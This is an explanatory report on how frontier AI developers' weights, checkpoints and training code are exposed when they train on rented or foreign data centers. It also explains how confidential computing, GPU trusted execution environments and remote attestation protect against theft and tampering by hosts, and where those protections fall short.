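# Security risks of training frontier AI models on foreign or untrusted compute

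## What a training run exposes to the owner of the machines

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Some developers of these models belong to companies with enormous computing fleets, such as Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates who uses the world's AI chips. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

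The host is the company that operates the machines for a developer, and the host state is the country where the data center is located. The host's staff have physical access to the servers, and its software usually starts and manages them. This gives the host, and anyone who can bribe, hack or coerce it, opportunities to attack that an ordinary outsider lacks.

### What sits on the machines

A model consists mainly of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training sets the weights' values. The chips take in a batch of data, usually text, and the model predicts what comes next. The software then works out how a small change to each weight would have improved the prediction. These corrections are called gradients. The optimizer, another part of the code, uses them to adjust every weight, then the cycle repeats with the next batch.

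No single chip can hold a frontier model, so the developer spreads the model and the data across the whole cluster. At every step the chips exchange and combine their results, a process called collective communication. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes networks that carry this traffic among tens of thousands of chips. Some runs are too large for one building. Microsoft connects data centers in different places with dedicated fiber to train a single model, so training traffic also travels over long-distance cables.

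Hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one broken server can halt a run that lasts several weeks. The training software therefore saves a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the weights and anything else it needs to resume. A long run can leave many checkpoints in the host's storage.

All this is large for a file and small for a data center. Take a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes each, in a 16-bit format, the weights fill 2 terabytes (TB). The full training state comes to about 16 bytes per weight in a common recipe:

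- 2 bytes for the weight and 2 for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, on which the optimizer works
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares

That makes 16 TB. Developers who use 8-bit numbers or a leaner optimizer need less.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) argues that the size of model weights helps the defender, because terabytes leaving a network are easier to notice than a short document. If a developer capped its outgoing connection at 10 megabits per second, the 2 TB of weights would take about 18 days to transfer, and the full 16 TB training state would take nearly five months. But the cap only slows a thief who has to use that connection. A host runs the network and has physical access to the machines, and the full state fits on one large hard disk.

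Training code and the know-how around it take up little space. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques that make one developer's models better than another's. These are found in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be revealed in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A rented cluster holds much of this material even when no big training run is under way. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A host may therefore be able to learn what failed as well as what worked.

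### Who owns the machines, and why

A developer with its own site controls the building, the servers and the software, but even developers that own sites rent some of their computing capacity. Meta has cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Google rents from SpaceX.

The most common owner is a large cloud company, or hyperscaler. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Specialist GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, rent out little besides AI chips. They include CoreWeave and the British company Nscale, with which Anthropic reportedly signed a six-year, $45 billion deal for 460 megawatts of capacity (Kobie, 2026, in *Reports*). Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. A developer with a Microsoft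 contract may therefore be training on machines owned by a company it did not choose.

A host can also be a competitor. SpaceX trains models of its own and rents data center capacity to Anthropic.

The exposure changes when a developer leases only a building, because it brings its own chips and runs its own software, while the landlord keeps some control over physical access, power and cooling. In a foreign joint venture, a local company or state fund owns part of the site, and control depends on how the partners divide the work. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for frontier AI data centers in both countries, which brought foreign sites of this scale into the policy debate.

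Developers accept these arrangements because of money, electricity and time. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes. Hyperscalers' capital spending is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

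A younger company like Anthropic rents computing capacity because it can't afford to buy what it needs outright. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus the company filed in October, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash on hand at $131 billion. Renting lets Anthropic pay over time, with future revenue expected to cover the bill, although Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time.

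Electricity can be harder to get than money. Buyers of gas generators face a six-year wait, which Anthropic avoided in November 2026 by paying $3.4 billion to take over the orders of another firm, OnePWR (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*). The generators supply 1.7 GW, nearly as much as the total for OpenAI's whole fleet a year earlier. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) describes the purchase as an attempt to gain an independent power supply. Most developers in a hurry will find it easier to rent compute from someone who already has a grid connection.

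The owner of the machines is sometimes abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists obstacles to building them in the United States: slow grid connections in parts of the country, permits, shortages of equipment and skilled labor, and county moratoriums on new data centers. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies, and Gulf sovereign funds also bring capital. Distance matters little for training because no users are waiting for an answer. It is unclear how strong the push abroad is, since the United States still has one of the world's fastest times from application to power, according to the same paper.

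### Theft, tampering and loss of access

Theft means copying the weights, a checkpoint, the data or the code. The developer keeps its own copy, so it may never notice the theft, and no one can recall the stolen copy. The thief avoids paying for the data, research and computing, and can also remove the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on data center security, stressed in a talk (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She considers the loss of control over who uses the model much worse than the lost investment.

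Tampering means changing the data, code, weights or arithmetic to make the model worse or give it behavior that someone else chose. Accidental faults can look similar. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without raising an alarm, and many such chips pass the factory's tests. A developer that finds odd numbers in a run has to consider bad hardware before suspecting the host.

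Loss of access covers anything that takes the machines away, such as a power failure, a broken contract, a government order or war. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Access can also end under the terms of an ordinary contract. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for its Colossus clusters, and either side can leave at 90 days' notice, according to a summary of SpaceX's prospectus by the investor InterCapital. That notice period is shorter than a training run of several months, and much shorter than the time it takes to find a replacement of that size.

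A remedy for one of these harms can make another worse. A developer that copies its checkpoints to a second site can survive the loss of the first, but someone can now steal them from either site. Confidential computing, hardware protection meant to keep data and code safe from the host while in use, addresses theft and some kinds of tampering but can't stop the host from turning off the power.

The host also faces a risk, since a tenant's code might attack the data center or its other customers. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "trust dilemma" among users, model owners and operators. The risk gives even an honest host a reason to monitor what runs on its machines, which a developer with secrets would want to prevent.

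### Training compared with serving

Once training ends, the developer serves the model by running copies of it to answer users' questions. Serving creates serious exposures because the public must be able to reach the model and the developer often places copies near users in several countries. If theft of the finished weights were the only concern, a widely deployed model might well be at greater risk than one still in training.

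A server that answers questions needs the model's weights and some software to run them. A training cluster also holds the gradients, the optimizer's averages, the training data and the training code, so a thief who takes the full state could continue the run. The cluster holds all this for weeks or months, while engineers replace broken parts, restart jobs and change settings, and each of these routine tasks gives somebody a reason to access the system.

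The largest difference is how far tampering can spread. If a host alters a copy of a finished model, that copy gives bad answers until the developer overwrites it from a clean original. During training, no clean original of the finished model exists yet, and a change to the weights at one step can carry into later steps and checkpoints, the finished model, and every version derived from it. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint only if it notices the change and can tell when it happened.

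Protection is also easier to design for serving a model than for training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility for running trained models that uses one-way data links and is meant to withstand attacks by the most advanced states, and says it could be built today with proven technologies. The design requires fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. A national security agency running one finished model could accept these restrictions, but they would be very hard for a team that changes its training code from week to week and has to replace failed hardware every day.

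### RAND's five security levels

The protection a system needs depends on the attacker. The usual scale comes from a 2024 study in which RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the corresponding class.

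| Level | Attacks that the system should likely stop | Typical attackers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; strong groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Organized crime and insiders | Criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
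| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

RAND's security levels are cumulative, and each has a list of suggested measures. Confidential computing first appears at SL4. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

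The scale has since come into common use. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some well below, though this was her personal impression because the companies do not publish their levels. The task force she co-leads has involved more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data center operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. For a July 2026 workshop on AI data center security, NIST (2026) scheduled one talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on a set of SL5 requirements for frontier data centers. But Guo and Tomlinson wrote that same month that the field still lacks established standards.

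RAND's scale of security levels needs care when a developer trains on someone else's machines, because it covers only theft, not tampering or loss of access. A site could meet a high level and still leave a run open to interruption. The scale also treats the cloud mostly as a protection. At SL1, the only physical measure listed is keeping the weights in a cloud provider's data center. RAND's 38 attack routes include vendors with inside access, but the state attacker it mostly had in mind is a foreign government that has to break in undetected. RAND warns that organizations based in a country whose intelligence services are known to use state power on their own soil will find their weights significantly harder to secure than the analysis implies.

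## How trusted execution environments protect work on CPUs and GPUs

Encryption has long protected data in storage and on the network. It does not normally protect data while a computer is working on it, because an ordinary processor needs unencrypted data to compute on. On a rented server, this exposes the contents of memory to the hypervisor, the software a host uses to divide a physical server into virtual machines and control them.

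Confidential computing tries to close this gap with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area inside a processor. The chip creates the keys that protect the TEE, and the host's software cannot read them. A training server needs this protection on both its CPUs, which run the operating system, load the data and hand out work, and its GPUs, which do nearly all the arithmetic. The data also needs protection as it moves between them. A batch of training data passes through several separate layers of encryption on its way from the developer to a GPU and back, and it is unencrypted for part of the way.

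### From the developer to the host's storage

The developer encrypts the batch on its own machine, using a key that it keeps, and uploads the encrypted files to the host's disks. The host can see how large the files are and when a server reads them, but not what they contain.

The encrypted files reach the host's site before the key that decrypts them. NVIDIA's design guide, *Confidential Computing for AI*, describes the usual order. A server at the site starts a TEE and produces signed evidence of the software inside it, a procedure called attestation. A key server sends the decryption key straight into the protected memory only after a separate service has checked the evidence. NVIDIA wrote the guide for companies that run finished models, but the same sequence works for training data, code and checkpoints. If the developer lets the host run the key server, the host holds the key and can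 decrypt the files at any time.

### Inside the CPU

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which reached the market in 2015, protect one application at a time. Even the operating system cannot read the protected part, called an enclave. This design keeps the amount of trusted code small. However, according to *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, by Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, code in an enclave cannot directly use operating system functions such as input and output, so adapting an application takes considerable work. Early SGX chips also set aside at most 128 megabytes of memory for all enclaves together. That is enough for 64 million model weights at two bytes each, while a frontier model may have a trillion.

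AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX later extended the boundary to a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). Existing software runs in a CVM with few changes, and the protected memory can be nearly as large as the server's. But far more code sits inside the boundary, and a serious bug in any of it can let an attacker in. Memory encryption also doesn't protect against someone who can log in, and Guo and colleagues add that a carelessly configured CVM may still let an administrator do so from outside.

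Both systems encrypt the CVM's memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that each CVM has its own temporary key. An engine in the CPU's memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The data is unencrypted inside the CPU because the processor has to compute with it. A thief who removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere gets only ciphertext.

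Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from overwriting the ciphertext or swapping one piece of memory for another. CPUs manage memory in pages, typically of 4 kilobytes, and the hypervisor normally decides which physical page a virtual machine gets for each of its addresses. AMD's chips therefore keep a table of each physical page's owner and the address the owner uses for it, and the hardware checks this table before it allows a write. The original SEV lacked the table, which is why NVIDIA recommends the SNP version. Intel uses a small signed program, the TDX module, which runs in a special mode of the CPU and manages the private pages, so the hypervisor can only request changes to them.

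A hypervisor that tries to read a CVM's private memory gets nothing useful on an Intel machine, but on AMD machines it has traditionally been able to read the ciphertext. The newest AMD server chips can hide the ciphertext too.

A developer that uses a CVM no longer has to trust the host's hypervisor, operating system or administrators to keep its data secret. It still has to trust:

- the CPU's circuits and microcode
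- the vendor's security firmware, which is the TDX module on Intel chips and the software of a small separate security processor on AMD chips
- the firmware, operating system and drivers inside the CVM
- its own training code and every library that the code loads

### Two guarantees that designers gave up for large memories

The encryption engine works on blocks of 16 bytes. In the modes that Intel and AMD use, it computes

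C = E<sub>K</sub>(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where P is the plain block, C is the ciphertext and E<sub>K</sub> is encryption with the CVM's key. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits by marking the places where they differ. T is a number that the engine derives from the block's address.

Because of T, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But at any one address, the same data always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, a property called deterministic encryption. Someone who can watch the ciphertext cannot directly read a value, but can tell when it changes and when an earlier value returns.

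The formula also doesn't depend on time, so it cannot provide freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version written. If somebody puts old ciphertext back at the same address, the CPU decrypts it as usual. TDX can store a short check value with each piece of memory to detect altered ciphertext, but this doesn't detect an old piece restored with its old check value, because the two still match.

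Counters would solve both problems. The engine would mix a counter into each encryption, so that repeated values looked different, and would reject any block whose counter was out of date. But an attacker can also roll back counters stored in ordinary memory, so each group of counters needs a counter of its own, and so on up to a value stored inside the chip. The first SGX chips used such a tree, which took up roughly a quarter of their protected memory. With 64-byte blocks and eight entries per group, a tree over 128 megabytes has 7 levels and a tree over a terabyte has 12. In the worst case, reading one block requires a check at every level.

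An integrity tree, which detects when old data has been put back into memory, was too slow and took too much space for confidential virtual machines (CVMs) with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so AMD and Intel left it out. Intel also dropped the tree from SGX when it brought large enclaves to its server chips in 2021. The choice was defensible because access control already stops the host's software from writing to private pages, so an attacker would need physical access to the memory modules or their wiring to put old ciphertext back.

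*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that the hardware detects replay attacks, in which an attacker replaces the current contents of memory with an old copy. The paper measures speed and does not test any security property. Its claim is reasonable if the attacker has only software, but it does not hold if the attacker has access to the memory bus.

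The compromise suits a developer training abroad less well than a cloud customer worried about a rogue administrator attacking through software, because the developer's suspected attacker may own the building and have plenty of time to open the servers.

### Across the link to the GPU

The developer's code can now read the batch inside the CVM, but the batch still has to reach a GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The host could tap this link, and a GPU can't read a CVM's private memory.

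NVIDIA introduced the first commercial confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, whose main chip is the H100, and released it for early testing in July 2023. The idea grew out of the existing film protection on NVIDIA's graphics chips, which kept decoded movies in an area of memory from which ordinary parts of the chip could not copy data. The confidential mode applies the same principle to computation by putting most of the GPU's memory into a protected region.

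When a confidential GPU starts, NVIDIA's driver in the CVM and the firmware on the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that lets two parties create a common key over a line that others can hear. From this secret they derive separate keys for different jobs and directions. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on an H100. A transfer then takes three steps:

1. The driver encrypts the batch with a session key and puts the result in a bounce buffer, a piece of shared memory that the host can read.
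2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext from the buffer over PCIe.
3. The engine checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and writes it into the GPU's protected region.

The link's encryption is stronger than the encryption that protects the CPU's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how each message gets a new 96-bit starting value, so two identical batches look unrelated in transit. A tag on each message reveals any change to it. Both ends also count messages, and the receiver uses its own count to decrypt, so an old message fails the check if it is sent again. This replay protection is practical on the link because messages arrive in order and each channel needs only one counter in each direction, whereas a CPU reads its memory in any order and would need a counter for every block.

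A firewall on the GPU stops the host from reading the protected region and most of the control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to configure the chip. NVIDIA also disables the debugging port and the performance counters, because an observer could use the counters to infer what a program is doing. The separate management processor on the motherboard, which data center technicians use to maintain servers remotely, can report only on the GPU's general health.

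Bounce buffers slow down data transfers, and every piece of software that uses one has to encrypt its data correctly. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are therefore working on a replacement, in which the PCIe hardware encrypts the link and the GPU reads the CVM's memory directly. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support this. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has the necessary hardware, but the software has lagged. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained its first support for link encryption in February 2026, and later versions will add more. The Blackwell machine that Asad and Grunseid tested for their June 2026 paper still used bounce buffers.

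### In the GPU's own memory

Once the batch reaches the H100, it is decrypted, and the GPU's processing cores compute on it at full speed in unencrypted memory. Not all descriptions make this clear. Asad and Grunseid, for example, write that model weights remain encrypted in GPU memory, whereas Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be unencrypted there while the GPU works on them.

NVIDIA treats the GPU's high-bandwidth memory as safe because it is inside the same sealed package as the processor, connected by dense internal wiring. By contrast, a server's main memory sits on removable modules, and someone can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and the processor to watch or alter the traffic. High-bandwidth memory has no socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the layers inside, which Gu and colleagues judge would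 be technically hard and very likely to destroy the chip.

The argument that this kind of attack is difficult is a good one against most attackers, but it is weaker against a state with its own chip laboratories. A host has thousands of identical GPUs, so it could ruin many of them while practicing. The review includes no attack of this kind on a working H100.

### From one GPU to the others

The GPUs in a server exchange the results of each training step over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips. The protection of this traffic has changed with each generation.

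On Hopper, the confidential mode at first covered only a single GPU. NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe, which lets one CVM use all eight GPUs in a server. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Guo and colleagues say that transfers between GPUs are also encrypted, but NVIDIA's white paper contradicts this for NVLink. During training, the traffic between GPUs includes gradients and often pieces of the model. A host that managed to tap the connections or switches inside a Hopper server could therefore read this data.

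NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. NVIDIA supports this for groups of up to eight GPUs in its HGX B200 and B300 servers. In confidential mode, the switches between the GPUs can't send a single message to several of them at once, so some programs have to use a slower method.

The newest systems extend the protected area from a server to a rack. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*, NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, with encrypted traffic on every bus. The Vera CPU is an Arm design, so it can't use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has to provide the CPU's protection as well as the GPU's, which makes the developer more dependent on one company than it would be with an Intel or AMD processor.

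In October 2026 NVIDIA also extended confidential computing support to the Grace Blackwell NVL72, an earlier rack of the same size, and introduced Confidential Bare Metal, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). With bare metal, the customer gets the whole physical server, without a hypervisor from the host, and runs its own software from the lowest layer up. NVIDIA aims this option particularly at frontier developers, who usually want entire machines. It removes the risk of an attack through the host's hypervisor, but the host still has physical access to the servers. Sina lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's confidential computing.

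A training cluster of 72,000 GPUs would fill a thousand 72-GPU racks, and the results of each training step have to travel between racks over an ordinary data center network that the host controls. A CVM can encrypt network traffic in software, as websites do. But training clusters get much of their speed from network cards that read GPU memory directly, and a TEE is designed to block such access by untrusted devices. Asad and Grunseid describe transfers between servers as structurally harder in confidential mode but did not measure them. NVIDIA is working on this problem too. The program of the CC Summit (2026), an industry meeting held in June, included a talk on NVIDIA's solution for confidential computing across several machines and on the difficulty of attesting dozens of chips as one system.

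### Back to the developer

To return results, the GPU's copy engine encrypts them with another session key and writes them to the bounce buffer. The driver in the CVM then collects and decrypts them. When the training code saves a checkpoint, the CVM encrypts it with a key that the developer controls before writing it to the host's disks.

Ordinary disk encryption, like memory encryption, doesn't guarantee that data is current. A host could return last week's checkpoint instead of yesterday's, and it would still decrypt correctly. The developer can guard against this by keeping its own record of the latest version. The developer also has to check what leaves the CVM unencrypted, because error messages and progress logs often go to the host's monitoring tools, and the host can learn details of the run from them.

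| Where the data is | Who holds the key | What the host can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the host's disks | The developer, then the CVM after attestation | File sizes and times of access |
| In the CVM's memory | The CPU | Ciphertext, at least with physical access; which pages are in use |
| In the bounce buffer and on PCIe | The driver in the CVM and the GPU | Ciphertext, with the size and timing of transfers |
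| In the GPU's memory | Nobody; the data is in plain form | Nothing, unless someone opens the package |
| On NVLink, Hopper | Nobody; the data is in plain form | Everything, for someone who taps the link |
| On NVLink, Blackwell and Vera Rubin | The GPUs | Ciphertext and the amount of traffic |
| On the network between racks | The developer's software, if it encrypts | Ciphertext and the amount of traffic; otherwise everything |

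### What an independent review found

Most public information about the confidential mode comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tried to check it independently. They modified the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver to watch its exchanges with the GPU, recorded the contents of shared memory, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and papers. They tested one H100 in a server with AMD processors, because their machine did not support the confidential mode for several GPUs. Their descriptions of NVLink encryption and direct PCIe encryption are based on documents rather than tests.

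The firewall mostly worked as NVIDIA had promised. The team read all of the control registers that a host can reach, about 4.2 million positions. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of them returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02%, or 1,042 positions, with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what those remaining registers do, and the team asked the company to explain why they need to stay open.

The researchers then identified six paths by which data moves between the CVM and the GPU:

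- **Commands to the GPU's control processor.** The driver encrypts the contents but not the information about the queue in which they wait. A host can follow the activity, and may be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands.
- **Small memory transfers through the same processor.** The contents are safe, but larger transfers take measurably longer, which could reveal their size.
- **Error reports.** The GPU encrypts these too. A host can tell that an error has occurred, and the team rated the risk as low.
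- **Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory.** The channel that sets this up leaves its queue unprotected. Signatures on the commands should still stop a host from inserting its own.
- **Wiping of GPU memory after use.** A host can read the wiping commands, though it can't forge them. It can interfere with the signal that tells the driver the job is done.
- **CUDA, the software through which programs use the GPU.** The team could not see how this path works, because NVIDIA does not publish the code.

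The CUDA path matters most for a training run because it handles the training data, the weights and the developer's own code. The team saw CUDA's driver collect the right keys and call standard encryption functions, which fits NVIDIA's account. They could not confirm that the driver protects everything it should, and they call their description of this path reasoned speculation.

None of the findings exposed any weights or training data. The conference slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For a training run, exposure of that context is probably the smaller worry, because the host supplies the electricity and the network and can already see when a run starts, pauses and fails. The possible interference with commands is more serious, because a TEE should protect the computation from tampering as well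 as spying. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publication.

### What the vendors exclude

Every vendor publishes a threat model, which states the attacks its product should withstand. Researchers sometimes break a TEE with an attack that the threat model does not cover. The vendor may then decline to treat the result as a flaw, even though customers are still exposed to the attack.

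All of them exclude denial of service, such as a host pausing a CVM or cutting its power. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that the keys disappear when a CVM shuts down or a GPU resets, so an interruption does not expose the data to the host. However, the developer loses all the work since the last checkpoint.

The vendors differ on physical attacks. NVIDIA promises protection against "basic" ones and excludes "sophisticated" ones. Its example of a basic attack is recording the traffic on a PCIe connection with a bus analyzer, a common laboratory instrument. Its white paper also lists the goal of preventing interposers on PCIe and on DDR memory, the kind in a server's main memory modules, from leaking data or code.

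NVIDIA cannot deliver the second half of that goal by itself on a server with Intel or AMD processors, because the CPU encrypts the main memory. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect the contents of memory modules that someone removes and reads elsewhere, but not to stop attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory. A developer who reads only NVIDIA's paper could wrongly conclude that the server is protected against an interposer on the memory bus.

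The CPU's weaker protection limits the security of the whole system. The CVM holds the batch in readable form before the GPU receives it, along with the keys for the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues conclude that compromising the CVM effectively defeats the GPU's protection as well. The package around the GPU's memory may be very hard to open, but an attacker with access to the server can target the memory modules next to the CPU instead if those are easier to attack.

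Side channels, a third area of exclusions, are signals such as timing, power use or memory access patterns from which an observer can infer secret data without reading it. AMD and Intel fix some of them in hardware or firmware and leave others to programmers, whom they advise to write sensitive code so that its timing does not depend on secret values. This is realistic for a short encryption routine but not for a training program with millions of lines of borrowed code. NVIDIA blocks some obvious channels, such as the performance counters, but Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that extracted information from NVIDIA GPUs through shared caches and electromagnetic emissions. Most of those attacks require the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim, which the confidential mode prevents by giving each GPU to one CVM. However, a host can still pick up emissions by putting an antenna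 next to any server it owns.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Anthropic trains on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. In the blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on, and says that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing.

In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which processes requests from people's phones on TPUs inside what Google calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. The service protects users' data from Google's own staff, but it does not offer a protected cluster to companies that rent TPUs to train their own models.

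Amazon's servers, including those with Trainium chips, run on its Nitro System, which combines custom hardware with a stripped-down hypervisor. Amazon says Nitro gives its employees no way to log in to a customer's machine or read the machine's memory. This addresses much the same concern as a CVM, but the customer has to trust Amazon's hypervisor, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to remove the need to trust the host's hypervisor.

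There appears to be much less public information about Google's and Amazon's chips than about NVIDIA's. Even with better documentation, a developer that trains on TPUs in Google's cloud or on Trainium in Amazon's would depend on a single company for the chip, the firmware and the data center. When a developer rents NVIDIA GPUs from CoreWeave, by contrast, NVIDIA makes the chip and its keys while CoreWeave runs the data center, so a dishonest host would have to defeat a product it didn't design.

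## How a developer checks a distant machine

The host's staff install the servers and switch them on. A developer on another continent can't see whether confidential mode is active or whether the machine has a genuine Intel or AMD processor, so the developer relies on attestation instead of an inspection.

Suppose a developer has leased a cluster abroad and wants to resume a training run there from a 16 TB checkpoint, which it has encrypted and copied to the host's disks. The host can copy the encrypted files at any time, so the checkpoint's secrecy depends on which machines receive the 32-byte decryption key.

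### Measuring what starts

Each server first has to start a CVM from a software image that the developer prepared. As it starts, the processor computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. On Intel's TDX, one register holds the hash of the virtual firmware, the first code to run. Four further registers, one of them in reserve, can record what loads afterward, such as the operating system and applications. Software can't write a chosen value into these four. It can only extend them:

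R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ m)

where H is the hash function, m is the hash of the new component and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order. If each program measures the next one before starting it, a malicious program can add to the record but can't remove its own entry.

AMD's SEV-SNP measures only the state at launch (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025), so the initial image has to check whatever it loads later.

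A dishonest host can still start the wrong image, turn on a debugging mode or use no CVM at all. Measurement lets the developer detect this in the next step, but doesn't prevent it.

### Signing the report

The developer sends the CVM a fresh random number, called a nonce. The processor includes the nonce in the report, along with the measurements, the security settings and the version of its security firmware. Without the nonce, the host could answer with a report saved from an earlier, untampered start.

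On an Intel server, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the report with an attestation key. A second Intel enclave signs that key with another key, which it derives from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version. Intel issues a certificate for this second key. The developer can follow the chain of signatures from the report to Intel's root certificate, which it already has. On an AMD server, the security processor signs the report with a key that its firmware derives from the chip's secrets, and the chain ends at AMD's root certificate.

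The host carries all these messages, so it can delay or drop them, but any change to the report invalidates the signature. To sign a false report, the host would need a stolen attestation key or a fake key that the chipmaker certified, either willingly or under legal compulsion.

### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

The CPU's report doesn't cover the GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and the GPU signs its own report with a key that traces back to identities in the silicon. Software in the CVM collects both reports and sends them to the developer's verification service, which may forward each report to the company that made the chip. For *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, the security company CENSUS tested a TDX server with H100 GPUs on Google Cloud, using services from both Intel and NVIDIA along with open-source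 tools.

The CVM's software links the two reports. The CPU's report shows that the CVM started with the approved driver and collection program. That program can confirm that the GPU's report came from the GPU that the driver set up its encrypted session with. If the developer checked both reports but not this software, it would know that two genuine chips existed but not that they were working together.

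A cluster of 72,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would produce 72,000 GPU reports and, with one CVM per server, 9,000 CPU reports. Checking them would take little computing time. Measurements in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that an ordinary check of a TDX report takes about 14 milliseconds, so one computer could check all 9,000 CPU reports in a little over two minutes, not counting the time to produce and send them. Handling exceptions takes more work, because every replacement for a failed part needs a new check.

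### Comparing the report with expected values

A valid signature shows that the report is genuine, but its contents may still be unacceptable, so the developer needs reference values to compare them with. The developer can build its own software image and compute the hashes from it, but relies on the chipmakers for the hashes and version numbers of their firmware.

This fails if the host supplies part of the CVM's software without publishing the source. Some clouds insert a paravisor, a thin layer between the customer's operating system and the hypervisor. Rezabek and colleagues note that Azure's paravisor was not open source before Microsoft introduced a version called OpenHCL. Customers could see the older software's hash but couldn't rebuild the software to check which code had produced the hash.

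Training code changes often, which complicates the check. The developer can add new reference values after every change, or it can measure a fixed base image that accepts any code with the developer's signature. The second option is more convenient, but anyone who obtains the signing key can get code into the run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists what RAND asks of confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, including that the code inside the TEE be specified in advance, audited and signed. The paper covers only serving models, but it suggests that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner's staff can't read them directly.

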